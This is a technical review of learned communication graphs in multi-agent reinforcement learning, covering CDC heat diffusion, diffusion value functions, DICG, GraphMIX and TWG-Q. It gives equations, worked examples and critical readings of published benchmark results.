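When agents exchange messages directly, they can learn about distant events only by relay, one link per round, and none of them has the overview needed to draw a good graph for the whole team. A coordinator has that overview, but it needs a perfect connection to every agent at every step. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues consider this realistic in a warehouse but not for a fleet of drones. Niu and colleagues showed their football players on physical robots, but that demonstration tested whether robots can drive the learned trajectories.

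Whether a sparse learned graph saves communication depends on where the computation runs. With 20 agents, if each one sends a separate message to every other, a round of decisions takes 380 one-way messages. With a coordinator, it takes 20 uploads and 20 replies. That total of 40 is the same whether the learned graph has 380 links or ten, so sparsity saves nothing. DGN with three neighbours and two layers sends 120 messages, and this number does depend on the graph. If one radio transmission can reach several receivers at once, a full broadcast takes only 20 transmissions per round.

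MAGIC is reported to communicate 27.4% more efficiently than the baselines on average, but this figure depends on how efficiency is measured. Niu and colleagues tested three predators on the 5×5 board, with three seeds and one round of messages, and measured how many steps communication saved. They divided that number by the density of the graph, which is the share of entries in the adjacency matrix that are 1.

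| Method | Steps saved by messages | Graph density | Steps saved ÷ density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 7.56 | 0.644 | 11.74 |
| GA-Comm | 5.87 | 0.514 | 11.39 |
| IC3Net | 6.42 | 0.638 | 10.06 |
| CommNet | 6.46 | 0.667 | 9.68 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 5.96 | 0.856 | 6.96 |

CommNet's density is 0.667 because every agent sends to every other agent, which fills six of the nine entries in the adjacency matrix and leaves the diagonal empty. MAGIC's graph is barely sparser, so its advantage over CommNet comes almost entirely from making better use of the messages. GA-Comm has by far the sparsest graph, and MAGIC's advantage over GA-Comm is 3%. The average advantage reaches 27.4% mainly because of the 69% advantage over IC3Net with TarMAC. The density also leaves out the uploads from which the coordinator computes the graph, so none of these ratios measures how many numbers the agents would have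 to transmit.

A learned graph could save bandwidth if deciding whether to use a link took much less data than sending the message. TarMAC's signatures suggest a way to do this, though none of the six methods uses it. Twenty agents could exchange only their 16-number signatures, and each could then request the 32-number values of the three senders that matched best. Sending signatures on 380 links and values on 60 would take 8,000 numbers, not counting the short requests, compared with 18,240 for TarMAC's full broadcast.

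Later researchers began to measure bandwidth directly. In *Learning Efficient Diverse Communication for Cooperative Heterogeneous Teaming*, Seraj, Wang and colleagues (2022) report a 200-fold reduction in required bandwidth for their method HetNet, in which agents within range exchange messages and learn to compress each one into a fixed number of bits. This reduction is in message size, which graph density does not measure. Bandwidth tests have remained rare. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues checked whether eleven methods had been tested under realistic conditions. Seven had been tested with a limited communication range, two with noisy messages, one with limited bandwidth and one with lost messages. GA-Comm and MAGIC had not been tested under any of these conditions.

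## Heat diffusion on a learned graph, 2020–2023

The attention-based methods of the previous section weight a message mainly by comparing its sender with its receiver. A link can also matter because of its place in the graph. If a single weak link joins two groups of robots, everything one group learns about the other has to cross it. Pesce and Montana (2020), in *Connectivity-driven Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Processes on Graphs*, therefore treat the communication graph as a network that conducts heat, and weight each message by how much heat would flow between the two agents. Their method, connectivity-driven communication (CDC), is different from denoising diffusion, which is best known for generating images.

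Two years later, *Learning multi-agent coordination through connectivity-driven communication* (Pesce and Montana, 2022) gave a fuller account with more baselines. It illustrates the idea with two communities of nodes joined by one link of strength 0.3. Removing every link below the 40th percentile of strength cuts the joining link and separates the communities, while selecting links by heat flow keeps that link.

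### From observations to heat

At every time step, CDC starts with pairs of agents. A small neural network $f_c$ reads the observations $o_i$ and $o_j$ of two agents and produces a message for that pair. A second network $f_s$ turns the message into one number, and a sigmoid function squeezes that number into the range between 0 and 1:

$$c_{ij} = c_{ji} = f_c(o_i, o_j), \qquad s_{ij} = s_{ji} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f_s(c_{ij})\big)$$

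The link strength $s_{ij}$ is the same in both directions, so the graph is undirected, and it changes with the observations, so the graph is dynamic. An agent's node strength is the sum of its link strengths, $d_i = \sum_j s_{ij}$, and is used where graph convolution uses the degree.

The next step puts the link strengths into a matrix $S$ and the node strengths on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and forms the normalised Laplacian:

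$$\hat{L} = D^{-1/2}(D - S)D^{-1/2} = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

The entries of $D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$ are $s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, which are exactly the weights of graph convolution from the first section. The Laplacian determines how heat spreads over the graph, through the heat equation and its solution, the heat kernel $H$:

$$\frac{\partial H(p)}{\partial p} = -\hat{L}\, H(p), \qquad H(p) = e^{-p\hat{L}} = \sum_k e^{-\lambda_k p}\, \phi_k \phi_k^{\top}$$

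Here $\lambda_k$ and $\phi_k$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\hat{L}$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of heat over the agents that keeps its shape while it fades at the rate $\lambda_k$. The entry $H_{ij}(p)$ is the amount of heat that started on agent $j$ and has reached agent $i$ after diffusion time $p$. Diffusion time is unrelated to the environment's time steps, because the whole diffusion is calculated within one step.

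One can also write the kernel as a sum over rounds of message passing:

$$H(p) = e^{-p} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{p^k}{k!} \big(D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}\big)^k$$

The term with the power $k$ corresponds to $k$ rounds of graph convolution without the learned matrices. The heat kernel is thus a mixture of zero, one, two and more rounds, with an average of $p$. A longer diffusion lets weight spread over longer chains of links.

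Finally, each agent adds up its pairwise messages, using the kernel's entries as weights, and a last network $f_a$ turns the sum into an action:

$$m_i = \sum_{j} H_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad a_i = f_a(m_i)$$

### Three agents in a chain

Suppose agents A and B have a link of strength 1, B and C have another, and the strength between A and C is 0. No agent has a link to itself. The node strengths are then 1, 2 and 1, and the normalised Laplacian is

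$$\hat{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.71 & 0 \\ -0.71 & 1 & -0.71 \\ 0 & -0.71 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where 0.71 stands for $1/\sqrt{2}$. Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2. Putting these and their eigenvectors into the formula for the kernel gives the weights that A uses:

$$H_{AA} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 e^{-p} + \tfrac14 e^{-2p}, \quad H_{AB} = \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}\big(1 - e^{-2p}\big), \quad H_{AC} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac12 e^{-p} + \tfrac14 e^{-2p}$$

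At $p = 1$, A gives itself a weight of about 0.468, B 0.306 and C 0.100. C receives weight despite having no direct link to A because two rounds of convolution connect them through B. The weights add up to 0.874, whereas attention shares always add up to 1.

CDC's kernel depends only on the relative strengths of the links. If every link strength doubles, so does every node strength, and the two factors $D^{-1/2}$ cancel the change. A team whose link strengths are 1, 1 and 0 has the same kernel as one whose link strengths are 0.01, 0.01 and 0. The predators in the first section have little to communicate once they all stand on the prey, but CDC cannot reduce their communication by weakening all links equally. The agents would have to shrink the messages $c_{ij}$ instead.

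The second concerns long diffusion times. As $p$ grows, every term with a positive eigenvalue fades, and only the term for the eigenvalue 0 remains. In a connected graph this gives

$$H_{ij}(p) \;\to\; \frac{\sqrt{d_i\, d_j}}{\sum_k d_k}$$

For agent A the limits are 0.250 for itself, 0.354 for B and 0.250 for C, so A gives C, which it has no link to, the same weight as itself. The limit depends on how strongly each agent is connected overall but not on which agents it is connected to, so the learned pattern of links is lost. For example, if four agents form two pairs, with strong links inside the pairs and very weak ones across, then in the limit every agent gives everyone a weight of 0.25, and this remains true if the agents swap partners.

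The limit applies to every graph CDC can produce, because a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 and so the graph is always connected. Whether this matters depends on how long the heat diffuses.

### How long the heat flows

CDC does not use one diffusion time for the whole team. For each pair of agents, it looks for the time at which the heat between them has settled, meaning that it changes by less than a fraction $\delta$ from one point in time to the next:

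$$\left| \frac{H_{ij}(p+1) - H_{ij}(p)}{H_{ij}(p)} \right| < \delta$$

Pesce and Montana set $\delta = 0.05$ and search over 300 evenly spaced time points. If no point meets the condition, the weight is 0 and the two agents do not communicate.

A rule that waits until the heat stops changing will tend to stop near the limit. How near depends on the distance between the time points, which neither version of the paper gives. The pseudocode computes $H(p)$ for $p$ from 1 to 300, which suggests that the points are one unit apart. The table shows how the rule affects agent A's weights in the chain with this spacing and with a spacing of 0.01.

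| Agent A's weight on | itself | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At diffusion time 1 | 0.468 | 0.306 | 0.100 |
| Settled, points 1 apart | 0.259 | 0.347 | 0.241 |
| Long-time limit | 0.250 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| Settled, points 0.01 apart | 0.990 | 0.102 | 0.021 |

With whole time units, the heat counts as settled at time 4 for A and C and at time 2 for B, and the weights are already close to the limit. On the finer grid, even fast changes are small from one point to the next, so the rule stops early. A then listens mostly to itself and gives C a fifth of the weight it gives B. The same rule and threshold thus give a nearly uniform mixture on the coarser grid and one that closely follows the links on the finer grid.

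Pesce and Montana ran CDC on a task with four agents (formation control, described below) with $\delta$ set to 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. The success rates were 0.93, 0.94, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.96, so the threshold made little difference. That is what one would expect on the coarse grid, where C's weight in the chain moves only from 0.247 to 0.226 over this range. On the fine grid, B's weight would fall from 0.236 to 0.064. The results are only weak evidence for the coarse grid, though, because agents can adapt to different weights during training.

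Even on the coarse grid, some of the pattern survives if the team splits into nearly separate groups. If the four agents again form two pairs, with link strengths of 1 within pairs and 0.01 between them, and the grid points are one unit apart, an agent's weight settles at about 0.47 on its partner and about 0.11 on each of the other two. A hundredfold difference in link strength therefore becomes a roughly fourfold difference in weight. Under this reading, CDC can separate clusters, but within a cluster it mostly ranks agents by how strongly they are connected overall.

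### Training through the kernel

CDC learns its graph from the task reward alone. It extends DDPG, which adjusts an agent's policy network, the actor, to raise the critic's score. Like Lowe and colleagues, Pesce and Montana give the critic all observations and actions during training, but they use a single critic for the team. This critic is an LSTM that reads each agent's observation and action in turn and computes the score from its final state, so its size doesn't depend on the number of agents.

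The gradient runs from the critic's score to the action, from there to the combined message $m_i$, and then splits according to the product rule:

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \theta} = \sum_j \Big( \frac{\partial H_{ij}}{\partial \theta}\, c_{ij} + H_{ij}\, \frac{\partial c_{ij}}{\partial \theta} \Big)$$

The first term adjusts the weights, and through them the link strengths, while the second adjusts the content of the messages. The matrix exponential is differentiable, so the first term needs no sampling or separate training signal. CDC drops no links at this stage, and it uses the Gumbel trick for the agents' discrete moves but not for the graph. The settling time is chosen from a grid, so it changes in jumps, and the derivation treats it as a constant.

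All agents share the same networks, which have two hidden layers of 64 units each. Training a team of four on one graphics card took about 8.3 hours on average.

### Four tasks for three to ten agents

Pesce and Montana tested CDC in the particle world, on four tasks that differ in what the agents can see. Navigation control is the cooperative navigation task from the first section, where each agent sees all landmarks and all other agents. In formation control, the agents form a regular polygon around a landmark, and each sees only the landmark. Line control is similar, but the agents spread out along the line between two landmarks. In dynamic pack control, two leaders see a landmark that moves as soon as the pack reaches it, while the other agents see only their own location.

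Each task had a small version with three or four agents and a large one with eight or ten. Pesce and Montana trained every method with five random seeds, kept the best model from each run and tested it on 100 further episodes. The preprint has five baselines and the journal version eight. Of the eight, independent DDPG, MADDPG (Lowe and colleagues) and MAAC, whose critic uses attention, exchange no messages while acting. ST-MARL is a graph network over space and time. The others are CommNet, TarMAC, When2Com, which compares the agents' encoded observations and drops weak links, and Intention Sharing, in which agents send predictions of what will happen next.

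The table gives success rates for formation and line control and the average number of landmarks caught for pack control, with columns for different numbers of agents. It omits independent DDPG and ST-MARL, which never succeeded at formation or line control and caught almost no landmarks in pack control.

| Method | Formation, 4 | Formation, 10 | Line, 4 | Line, 10 | Pack, 4 | Pack, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
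| CDC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| CommNet | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| TarMAC | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| When2Com | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Intention Sharing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| MAAC | 0.66 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| MADDPG | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 |

In formation control with ten agents, CDC succeeded in 99% of episodes, while no baseline succeeded in more than 4%. CDC teams needed about 15 of the 50 available steps. In navigation control, where every agent sees everything, the differences were small. With ten agents, CDC's average reward was −102.7 and CommNet's was −104.5, with a spread of about 10 for each.

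CDC has the best result on 21 of the 24 measurements in the journal version, although Pesce and Montana state that it beats all competitors on all metrics. Independent DDPG had slightly fewer collisions in navigation control with ten agents (8.83 against 9.03), and Intention Sharing had slightly smaller distances in both versions of pack control. Pesce and Montana also report that CDC's advantage grows with the number of agents. That holds for formation control and, compared with MAAC, for line control, but in pack control CDC's lead over Intention Sharing shrank from 0.16 landmarks with four agents to 0.01 with eight.

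The published spreads do not help much in judging such small gaps. A success rate of 0.66 has a spread of ±0.47, which is what individual episodes scored 0 or 1 would give. The spreads therefore describe variation between single episodes, not between the five training runs.

It is also unclear what explains the large gaps. In formation control, an agent that sees the landmark knows its own position relative to it, so agents that pool their observations know where everyone is. CommNet and TarMAC also share information about every agent with all the others, but they failed. MAAC, whose agents send no messages, solved the four-agent version in 66% of episodes and did better than both in line control. Messages were therefore not necessary with four agents, and they were far from sufficient. CDC learned better than the other communicating methods from similar information, but the results don't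 show which of its parts made the difference.

### Is it the kernel?

CDC differs from CommNet in its graph, heat kernel, pairwise messages and recurrent critic. In CommNet, an agent sends the same message to every receiver, while in CDC the message $c_{ij}$ already combines what both agents see. Any of these differences could explain the results, and Pesce and Montana ran ablations to separate some of them.

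They replaced the heat kernel with an average of observations from either all the other agents or the two nearest neighbours, and tried each average with a recurrent and with an ordinary critic. The journal version adds a MADDPG with a recurrent critic and a version of CDC that computes its weights with a softmax, the function used to compute attention weights. CDC with the heat kernel reached the highest reward, averaging over two neighbours beat averaging over all the other agents, and the recurrent critic helped overall.

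The softmax comparison is the most informative because it replaces the weights and leaves most of the rest unchanged. The two averaging versions also change the content of the messages, since by the paper's description they average plain observations instead of pairwise messages. All these comparisons use formation control with four agents, and the results are learning curves. The ten-agent version, where CDC's lead is largest, has no ablation. No experiment uses the link strengths $s_{ij}$ directly as weights, a test that would show whether the diffusion adds anything to the graph it starts from.

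A trained CDC team can also take on new members, because the networks are shared and the kernel works for any number of agents. Pesce and Montana trained four agents on pack control, tested teams of three to eight, and measured the distance from the landmark to the farthest agent. This distance rose only from 1.06 to 1.13 for CDC, but from 2.34 to 6.49 for independent DDPG. A team can stay close to the landmark without catching it, however. In the main experiment with eight agents, CommNet and MAAC had distances of 1.13 and 1.15 but caught only 0.07 and 0.01 landmarks on average. The enlarged CDC team stayed near the landmark, but the test does not show that it still caught any.

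### What the learned graphs look like

Pesce and Montana's snapshots of formation control show many strong links at the start of an episode and only links between neighbours once the agents have formed the polygon. In pack control, the snapshots show strong links between leaders and followers from early on, but few among the leaders or among the followers. The links averaged over an episode divide the pack into two communities, each with one leader.

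These patterns make sense for the tasks, because the followers cannot find the landmark without a leader, and an agent already at its corner of the polygon has little need of distant teammates. The journal version also counts the links per agent at the first and last steps of an episode.

| Task | Links per agent, first step | Links per agent, last step |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation control, 10 agents | 1.7 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
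| Line control, 10 agents | 2.5 ± 0.9 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Formation control, 10 agents | 2.2 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |
| Dynamic pack control, 8 agents | 1.4 ± 0.9 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |

In formation control, the average number of links per agent hardly changes, so the counts do not show a dense graph becoming sparse. The spread between agents falls from 1.7 to 0.3, so by the end nearly every agent has two links, as in a polygon where each corner is linked to its two neighbours. The number of links drops clearly only in line control, and it rises in navigation control. In pack control the spread grows, which fits a graph where a few leaders have many links.

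The counts need some caution because sigmoid strengths are never exactly 0 and heat eventually reaches every agent, so a strict count would give each of ten agents nine links. A figure near two must come from ignoring weak links or adding up weights, and the paper does not specify which.

In the long-time limit of the diffusion, every agent gives a strongly connected agent a high weight, so all followers would listen to the two leaders in the same proportions. Two communities are visible in pack control, so the heat cannot have reached this limit between them. They resemble the two pairs in the worked example, where very weak links between groups left a fourfold difference in weight.

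### What each agent has to know

Pesce and Montana present CDC as centralised training with decentralised execution. In the journal version they write that during execution each agent decides "using only their own information", but in their formulas the message $c_{ij}$ is a function of two observations, so agent $i$ cannot compute it without receiving $o_j$ or something derived from it. The critic is not used after training, but the communication step remains, as they note.

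With the heat kernel, an agent needs the strength of every link in the graph to compute how much heat reaches it from another agent. In a team of ten, that means 45 links, only nine of which involve the agent itself. CDC therefore needs either a central coordinator, like GA-Comm and MAGIC, or a broadcast of every observation to every agent, which takes 90 one-way messages per time step for ten agents. After the broadcast, each agent can compute the whole graph itself because all agents share the same networks.

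Unlike the predators' relay in the first section, CDC does not forward messages along the links. In the chain, heat flows from C to A through B, but CDC computes the message $c_{AC}$ from the observations of A and C. A therefore has to receive information directly from C, even though the link strength between them is 0.

In his thesis, Pesce (2023) describes CDC as first building a fully connected graph of pairwise exchanges and then giving each link a weight. He also classes its communication as not targeted. This puts CDC with the methods that learn how much weight each message should get but leave open which messages to send. For robots with limited radio range, CDC would need another way to compute its graph.

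### Diffusing rewards over a known graph

*Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to training by diffusing rewards instead of weights on messages. It starts from an influence graph, in which a link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ means that $i$'s state and action can affect what happens to $j$ next. Each agent has a local reward, and the team's reward is the average of these. In a team of thousands, one agent's action barely changes the team's reward, so a critic that predicts that reward gives each agent a very weak signal.

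Their Diffusion Value Function gives each agent its own value. With $R^t$ as the list of all local rewards at time step $t$, $A$ as the adjacency matrix of the influence graph, $D$ now holding the number of agents that influence each agent, and $\gamma$ as the discount factor, it is

$$V_D(S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Gamma^{t+1} R^t \,\Big|\, S^0 = S \Big], \qquad \Gamma = \gamma A D^{-1}$$

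Here $S$ is the state of the environment, no longer the matrix of link strengths. Multiplying by $\Gamma$ splits each agent's reward equally among all agents that influence it, and applies the discount. Credit for later rewards spreads further along the graph. Suppose the agents again form the chain A–B–C, but each also has a link to itself, which this method requires. If C earns a reward of 1 at the first step, B and C each get a credit of $0.5\gamma$ and A gets none, since A cannot affect C that quickly. If C earns the reward one step later, A gets $0.17\gamma^2$ and B and C get $0.42\gamma^2$ each.

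The shares always add up to the discounted reward, so the average of all agents' values equals the ordinary value of the team. Raising some agents' values without lowering any other agent's value therefore also raises the team's value. For very late rewards, the shares in this chain approach 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, regardless of which agent earned the reward. The link pattern fades in the same way in CDC, but the fading does less harm here because the discount has already made the credit small.

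Rashwan and colleagues tested the new value in the critic of a standard actor–critic algorithm, comparing it with other critics and keeping the actor the same. In a firefighting task, each agent chooses which of several neighbouring homes to protect, and fires spread between homes. The average fire level was 2.64 with the diffusion critic, 2.71 with a critic that counts the rewards of direct neighbours, 2.96 with one that counts only the agent's own reward and 2.98 with one that predicts the team's reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from counting direct neighbours' rewards, and diffusion over longer distances added a little more.

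For the actor, Rashwan and colleagues designed the Learned DropEdge GNN, which controls when agents send messages. At each time step, an agent uses its own observation, its memory and a separate memory for each link to compute the probability of sending a message to each neighbour, then sends each message with that probability. This needs nothing from the receiver, so an agent can leave a message unsent without first exchanging information about it, unlike in GA-Comm, MAGIC or CDC.

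They tested this on two simulated wireless networks, where transmitters choose how much power to use and each message uses additional power. One task rewards service quality and the other energy efficiency. The figures below are rewards averaged over several values of the power used per message.

| Version | Service quality | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sending, diffusion critic | 0.32 | 3.0 |
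| Learned sending, no critic | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Always send, diffusion critic | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| Never send, diffusion critic | 0.27 | 2.4 |

Learning when to send beat both fixed rules, and it beat sending every time by about 7% and 11%. Fixing the links reduced performance more than removing the critic did in the energy task, but less in the service task. The gains come from settings where sending a message reduces the reward, which is when Pynadath and Tambe's theorem allows not sending to be the better choice.

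Rashwan and colleagues also worked at a different scale from CDC. They trained on networks of 5,000 nodes and tested on 10,000 in a graph-colouring task where messages had no penalty and the agents sent all of them. The method reaches this scale by assuming more than CDC does, since the designers must supply an influence graph that stays fixed. In the wireless tasks the true influence graph is dense, because every transmitter can interfere with many others, and the researchers replaced it with a sparse approximation. The agents learn when to use the links they are given but cannot add new ones.

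## Weighted graph convolution and time, 2020–2025

CDC, the heat-diffusion method of the previous section, computes its graph from what the agents observe at a single moment, but much cooperation takes longer. In StarCraft, one unit may have to draw fire for several steps while another reloads, and observations from a single step don't show which units are cooperating this way. From 2020, researchers combined graph convolution with learned link weights. Some later methods compute those weights, or the links themselves, from the agents' recent history.

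### A weight on every link

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DICG, which links every agent to every other and lets self-attention set the weights. An encoder first turns agent $i$'s observation into a vector $e_i$. The weight that $i$ puts on agent $j$, and the graph convolution that uses it, are

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_j^{\top} W_a e_i)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_k^{\top} W_a e_i)}, \qquad H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(M H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big)$$

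Here $M$ is the table of all the weights $\mu_{ij}$, $H^{(0)}$ stacks the vectors $e_i$, and $W_a$ and $W^{(l)}$ are learned matrices. The formula omits graph convolution's usual correction for the number of links because each agent's weights already add up to 1. DGN computes attention shares in each layer over a few nearby agents, whereas DICG computes $M$ once per time step over the whole team and uses it in both layers. At the end, DICG adds $e_i$ back to agent $i$'s result.

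Li and colleagues built two versions of DICG, both trained with PPO. PPO compares the team's reward after a move with what a critic predicted, and makes the move more likely if the reward was higher. In the first version, agents choose their actions from the combined vectors, so they need one another's observations while they act. In the second, only the critic uses the graph, and only during training. The critic predicts from the combined vectors, while each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations. The weights therefore never scale a message between acting agents, but they help the critic relate the agents' situations to each other, which gives the policies a better signal to learn from.

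The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds. The first three columns cover SMAC maps (eight marines against nine, three Stalkers against five Zealots, six Hydralisks against eight Zealots), and the last two cover the traffic junction.

| Version | 8 v 9 | 3 v 5 | 6 v 8 | Junction, medium | Junction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph used while acting | 72 | 96 | 9 | 80.5 | 22.8 |
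| Graph used only in training | 87 | 99 | 0 | 90.8 | 82.2 |
| No graph, own observations | 65 | 94 | 0 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| No graph, all observations joined | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents that communicated did worse than their silent counterparts in four of the five columns. On the hard junction, with up to 20 cars, they also did far worse than cars without any graph. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem rules this out for teams that play optimally, so the failure must come from learning. A policy is harder to train on a mixture of 20 observations than on its own observation alone, and the problem is worse in the last row, where each policy receives all the observations concatenated. The exception is the map with six Hydralisks, where only the communicating version won any games, with a win rate of 9% and a spread of 9 points.

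For the hard junction, Li and colleagues also replaced the learned weights in the training-only version with equal ones. Its success rate fell from 82.2% to 72.0%, close to the 69.4% without a graph, so most of the gain on this task came from the weights. Li and colleagues print their 82.2% beside the 82.3% that GA-Comm reached with messages, as results on the same task. The comparison is doubtful because they set the cars' vision to one square, which probably means a 3×3 block, while GA-Comm's cars saw only their own square. The silent cars' 69.4% supports that reading, since it is close to the 73% to 74% in earlier papers that used the 3×3 view.

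One test of DICG is a predator-prey game in which eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10×10 board. A capture requires two predators next to the prey, and a predator that tries alone is penalised. Early in training a predator is usually alone when it tries, so it can learn to avoid prey altogether, a failure known as relative overgeneralisation. Both versions of DICG learned to hunt under every penalty tested, while predators without a graph learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. As the penalty increased, DICG's agents put more weight on distant teammates. This makes sense if they have to find a partner before approaching the prey, and a rule that links only near neighbours would have prevented them from doing so.

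*Graph Convolutional Value Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Naderializadeh, Hung and colleagues, 2020) introduces GraphMIX, which replaces QMIX's mixing network with a weighted graph. The graph links every pair of agents, and each agent's node starts with a single number, the value the agent assigns to its chosen action. Attention over the agents' histories sets the link weights. Message passing with non-negative parameters then combines the agents' values into the team value, so, as in QMIX, a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. On some maps the graph also divides the team's reward into a share for each agent, which serves as a separate training signal. The graph is used only in training. GraphMIX clearly beat QMIX on four of the nine harder SMAC maps. With equal weights on all links, however, it did nearly as well on three very hard maps, and slightly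 better on one of them, MMM2. Naderializadeh and colleagues suspect that attention suited MMM2 badly because its team mixes several types of unit. Learned weights therefore do not always bring the benefit that DICG showed on the junction.

### Weights from a sequence of observations

Of these two methods, only the weaker version of DICG uses the weights while the team is acting. *Temporal Dynamic Weighted Graph Convolution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022) returned to agents that communicate while they act, and made the weights depend on the recent past. (The first author is not the Liu who worked on G2ANet.) Its method, TWG-Q, processes each time step as follows.

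A small network encodes agent $i$'s current observation as a feature vector $f_i$. Separately, a temporal convolutional network reads the sequence of $i$'s observations up to the present. Such a network slides a short filter along the sequence. With filter size 3 and a gap $d$ between the steps it reads, its output at step $t$ is

$$F(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{2} w_F(j)\; x_{t - d j}$$

TWG-Q stacks three layers, each of which combines only the present input and the inputs $d$ and $2d$ steps earlier. Each layer adds its result to its input, so it can leave useful features unchanged. A weight encoder then turns the output at step $t$ into a vector $w_i$ with one number per agent, which sets how much weight agent $i$ gives each teammate's features.

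These vectors become the rows of a matrix. The underlying graph is complete, so its adjacency matrix $A$ contains only ones, and multiplying each entry of $A$ by the corresponding weight gives the weighted matrix $B$. TWG-Q adds the identity matrix $I$, which gives every agent a link to itself, and applies two layers of graph convolution:

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{clip}(B + I)\, H^{(l-1)}\, W^{(l)}\big), \qquad H^{(0)} = (f_1, \dots, f_n)$$

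The clip function limits the entries to a range that the paper doesn't give. Each agent then feeds its result, its own features $f_i$ and a memory of earlier steps into a network that estimates the value of each action. During training, a mixing network like QMIX's combines the chosen actions' values into the team value. The gradient of the error in the team value passes back through the mixing network and the convolution layers to the weight encoder, so the weights need no separate training signal.

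By this description, agent $i$ in TWG-Q sets its weights before any message arrives, using only its own observations, such as which teammates it has seen fighting nearby. In attention, a sender's features also help determine how much weight its message gets.

### One layer by hand

The hunt with two prey from the first section can show what the weights do. Predator 1 sees one prey, predator 3 sees the other, and predator 2 sees nothing. Each row of $H^{(0)}$ below holds a predator's flag and the prey's column and row. Suppose the weight encoder has produced the matrix on the left, and that clipping, $W$ and $\sigma$ change nothing:

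$$B + I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Predator 2's new vector is $0.8\,(1,4,2) + 1\,(0,0,0) + 0.1\,(1,2,4) = (0.9, 3.4, 2.0)$. Dividing by the flag gives column 3.8, row 2.2, which is close to the first prey. With equal weights, the same two messages gave column 3, row 3. Unequal weights correct much of the error from summing conflicting messages, provided they clearly favour one sender. Predator 3's weights do not, and it ends up with $(1.6, 4.4, 5.2)$, or column 2.8, row 3.3, because a message with weight 0.6 distorted its own observation.

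The layer also makes the numbers larger. Attention weights add up to 1, but predator 2's row adds up to 1.9, and after the second layer its flag has grown from 0.9 to 1.94. The clip function limits each entry but not the sum, which includes 26 teammates in a team of 27, so $W$ has to learn a suitable scale for each team size.

### How far back the weights look

The receptive field of a temporal convolution is the stretch of time that influences one output. With filter size 3, a single layer with gap 1 reads three consecutive steps, and each further layer with gap $d$ extends the field by $2d$ steps. If the gaps double from layer to layer (1, 2, 4), the field grows from 3 steps to 7 and then 15, which is $2^{k+1} - 1$ after $k$ layers. Liu, Dou and colleagues give the formula $3^{k+1} - 1$ instead.

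| Layers | Gaps doubling: steps covered | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 |
| 3 | 15 | 80 |
| 4 | 31 | 242 |

The printed formula can't be right, because one layer with a filter of size 3 reads three steps whatever the gap is, not eight. Tripling the gap with each layer would give 3, 9 and 27 steps, which doesn't match either. Most likely, a 3 was printed in place of a 2. The paper doesn't state the gaps, but it tests fields of 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, each of which is one more than a value in the middle column. The three-layer network in the main experiments therefore probably looked back about 15 steps.

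### Slow weapons and very hard maps

Liu, Dou and colleagues tested TWG-Q with five seeds on four SMAC maps from the hardest category and on two maps of their own, built around slow-reloading weapons. On the first, one Marauder and two Hellions fight eight Marines, and a Hellion hits hard but can attack only every three steps. On the second, a Ghost whose nuclear missile takes six steps to recharge fights a Battlecruiser. The baselines were four methods with communication (CommNet, DGN, DICG and G2ANet) and two without it (QMIX and its successor QPLEX).

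On MMM2, where a team of ten combines marines, two Marauders and a flying medic, TWG-Q had a median win rate of almost 90%, while the communicating baselines stayed below 20%. TWG-Q beat QMIX by around 50% both on MMM2 and on the map with 27 marines against 30. It won about 50% and 20% of games on the two remaining hard maps, where QMIX and QPLEX did poorly. It won about half its games on the Hellion map, where no other method won more than 20%. On the Ghost map it won nearly all its games, about 20% more than QMIX, and the remaining methods failed.

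TWG-Q's lead of about 70 points over the four other communicating methods on MMM2 is weaker evidence for its learned weights than it seems. QMIX, whose agents send no messages, won roughly 40% to 60% of games there, depending on whether TWG-Q's 50% lead over it is in percentage points or relative. That is at least twice the win rate of those four methods. TWG-Q contains QMIX's mixing network, so part of its lead over them must come from there. Its lead over QMIX is more relevant and still large, but TWG-Q adds both messages and learned weights to QMIX. No experiment gives all links equal weight, as the ablations of DICG and GraphMIX did, so the results can't show how much the weights contribute.

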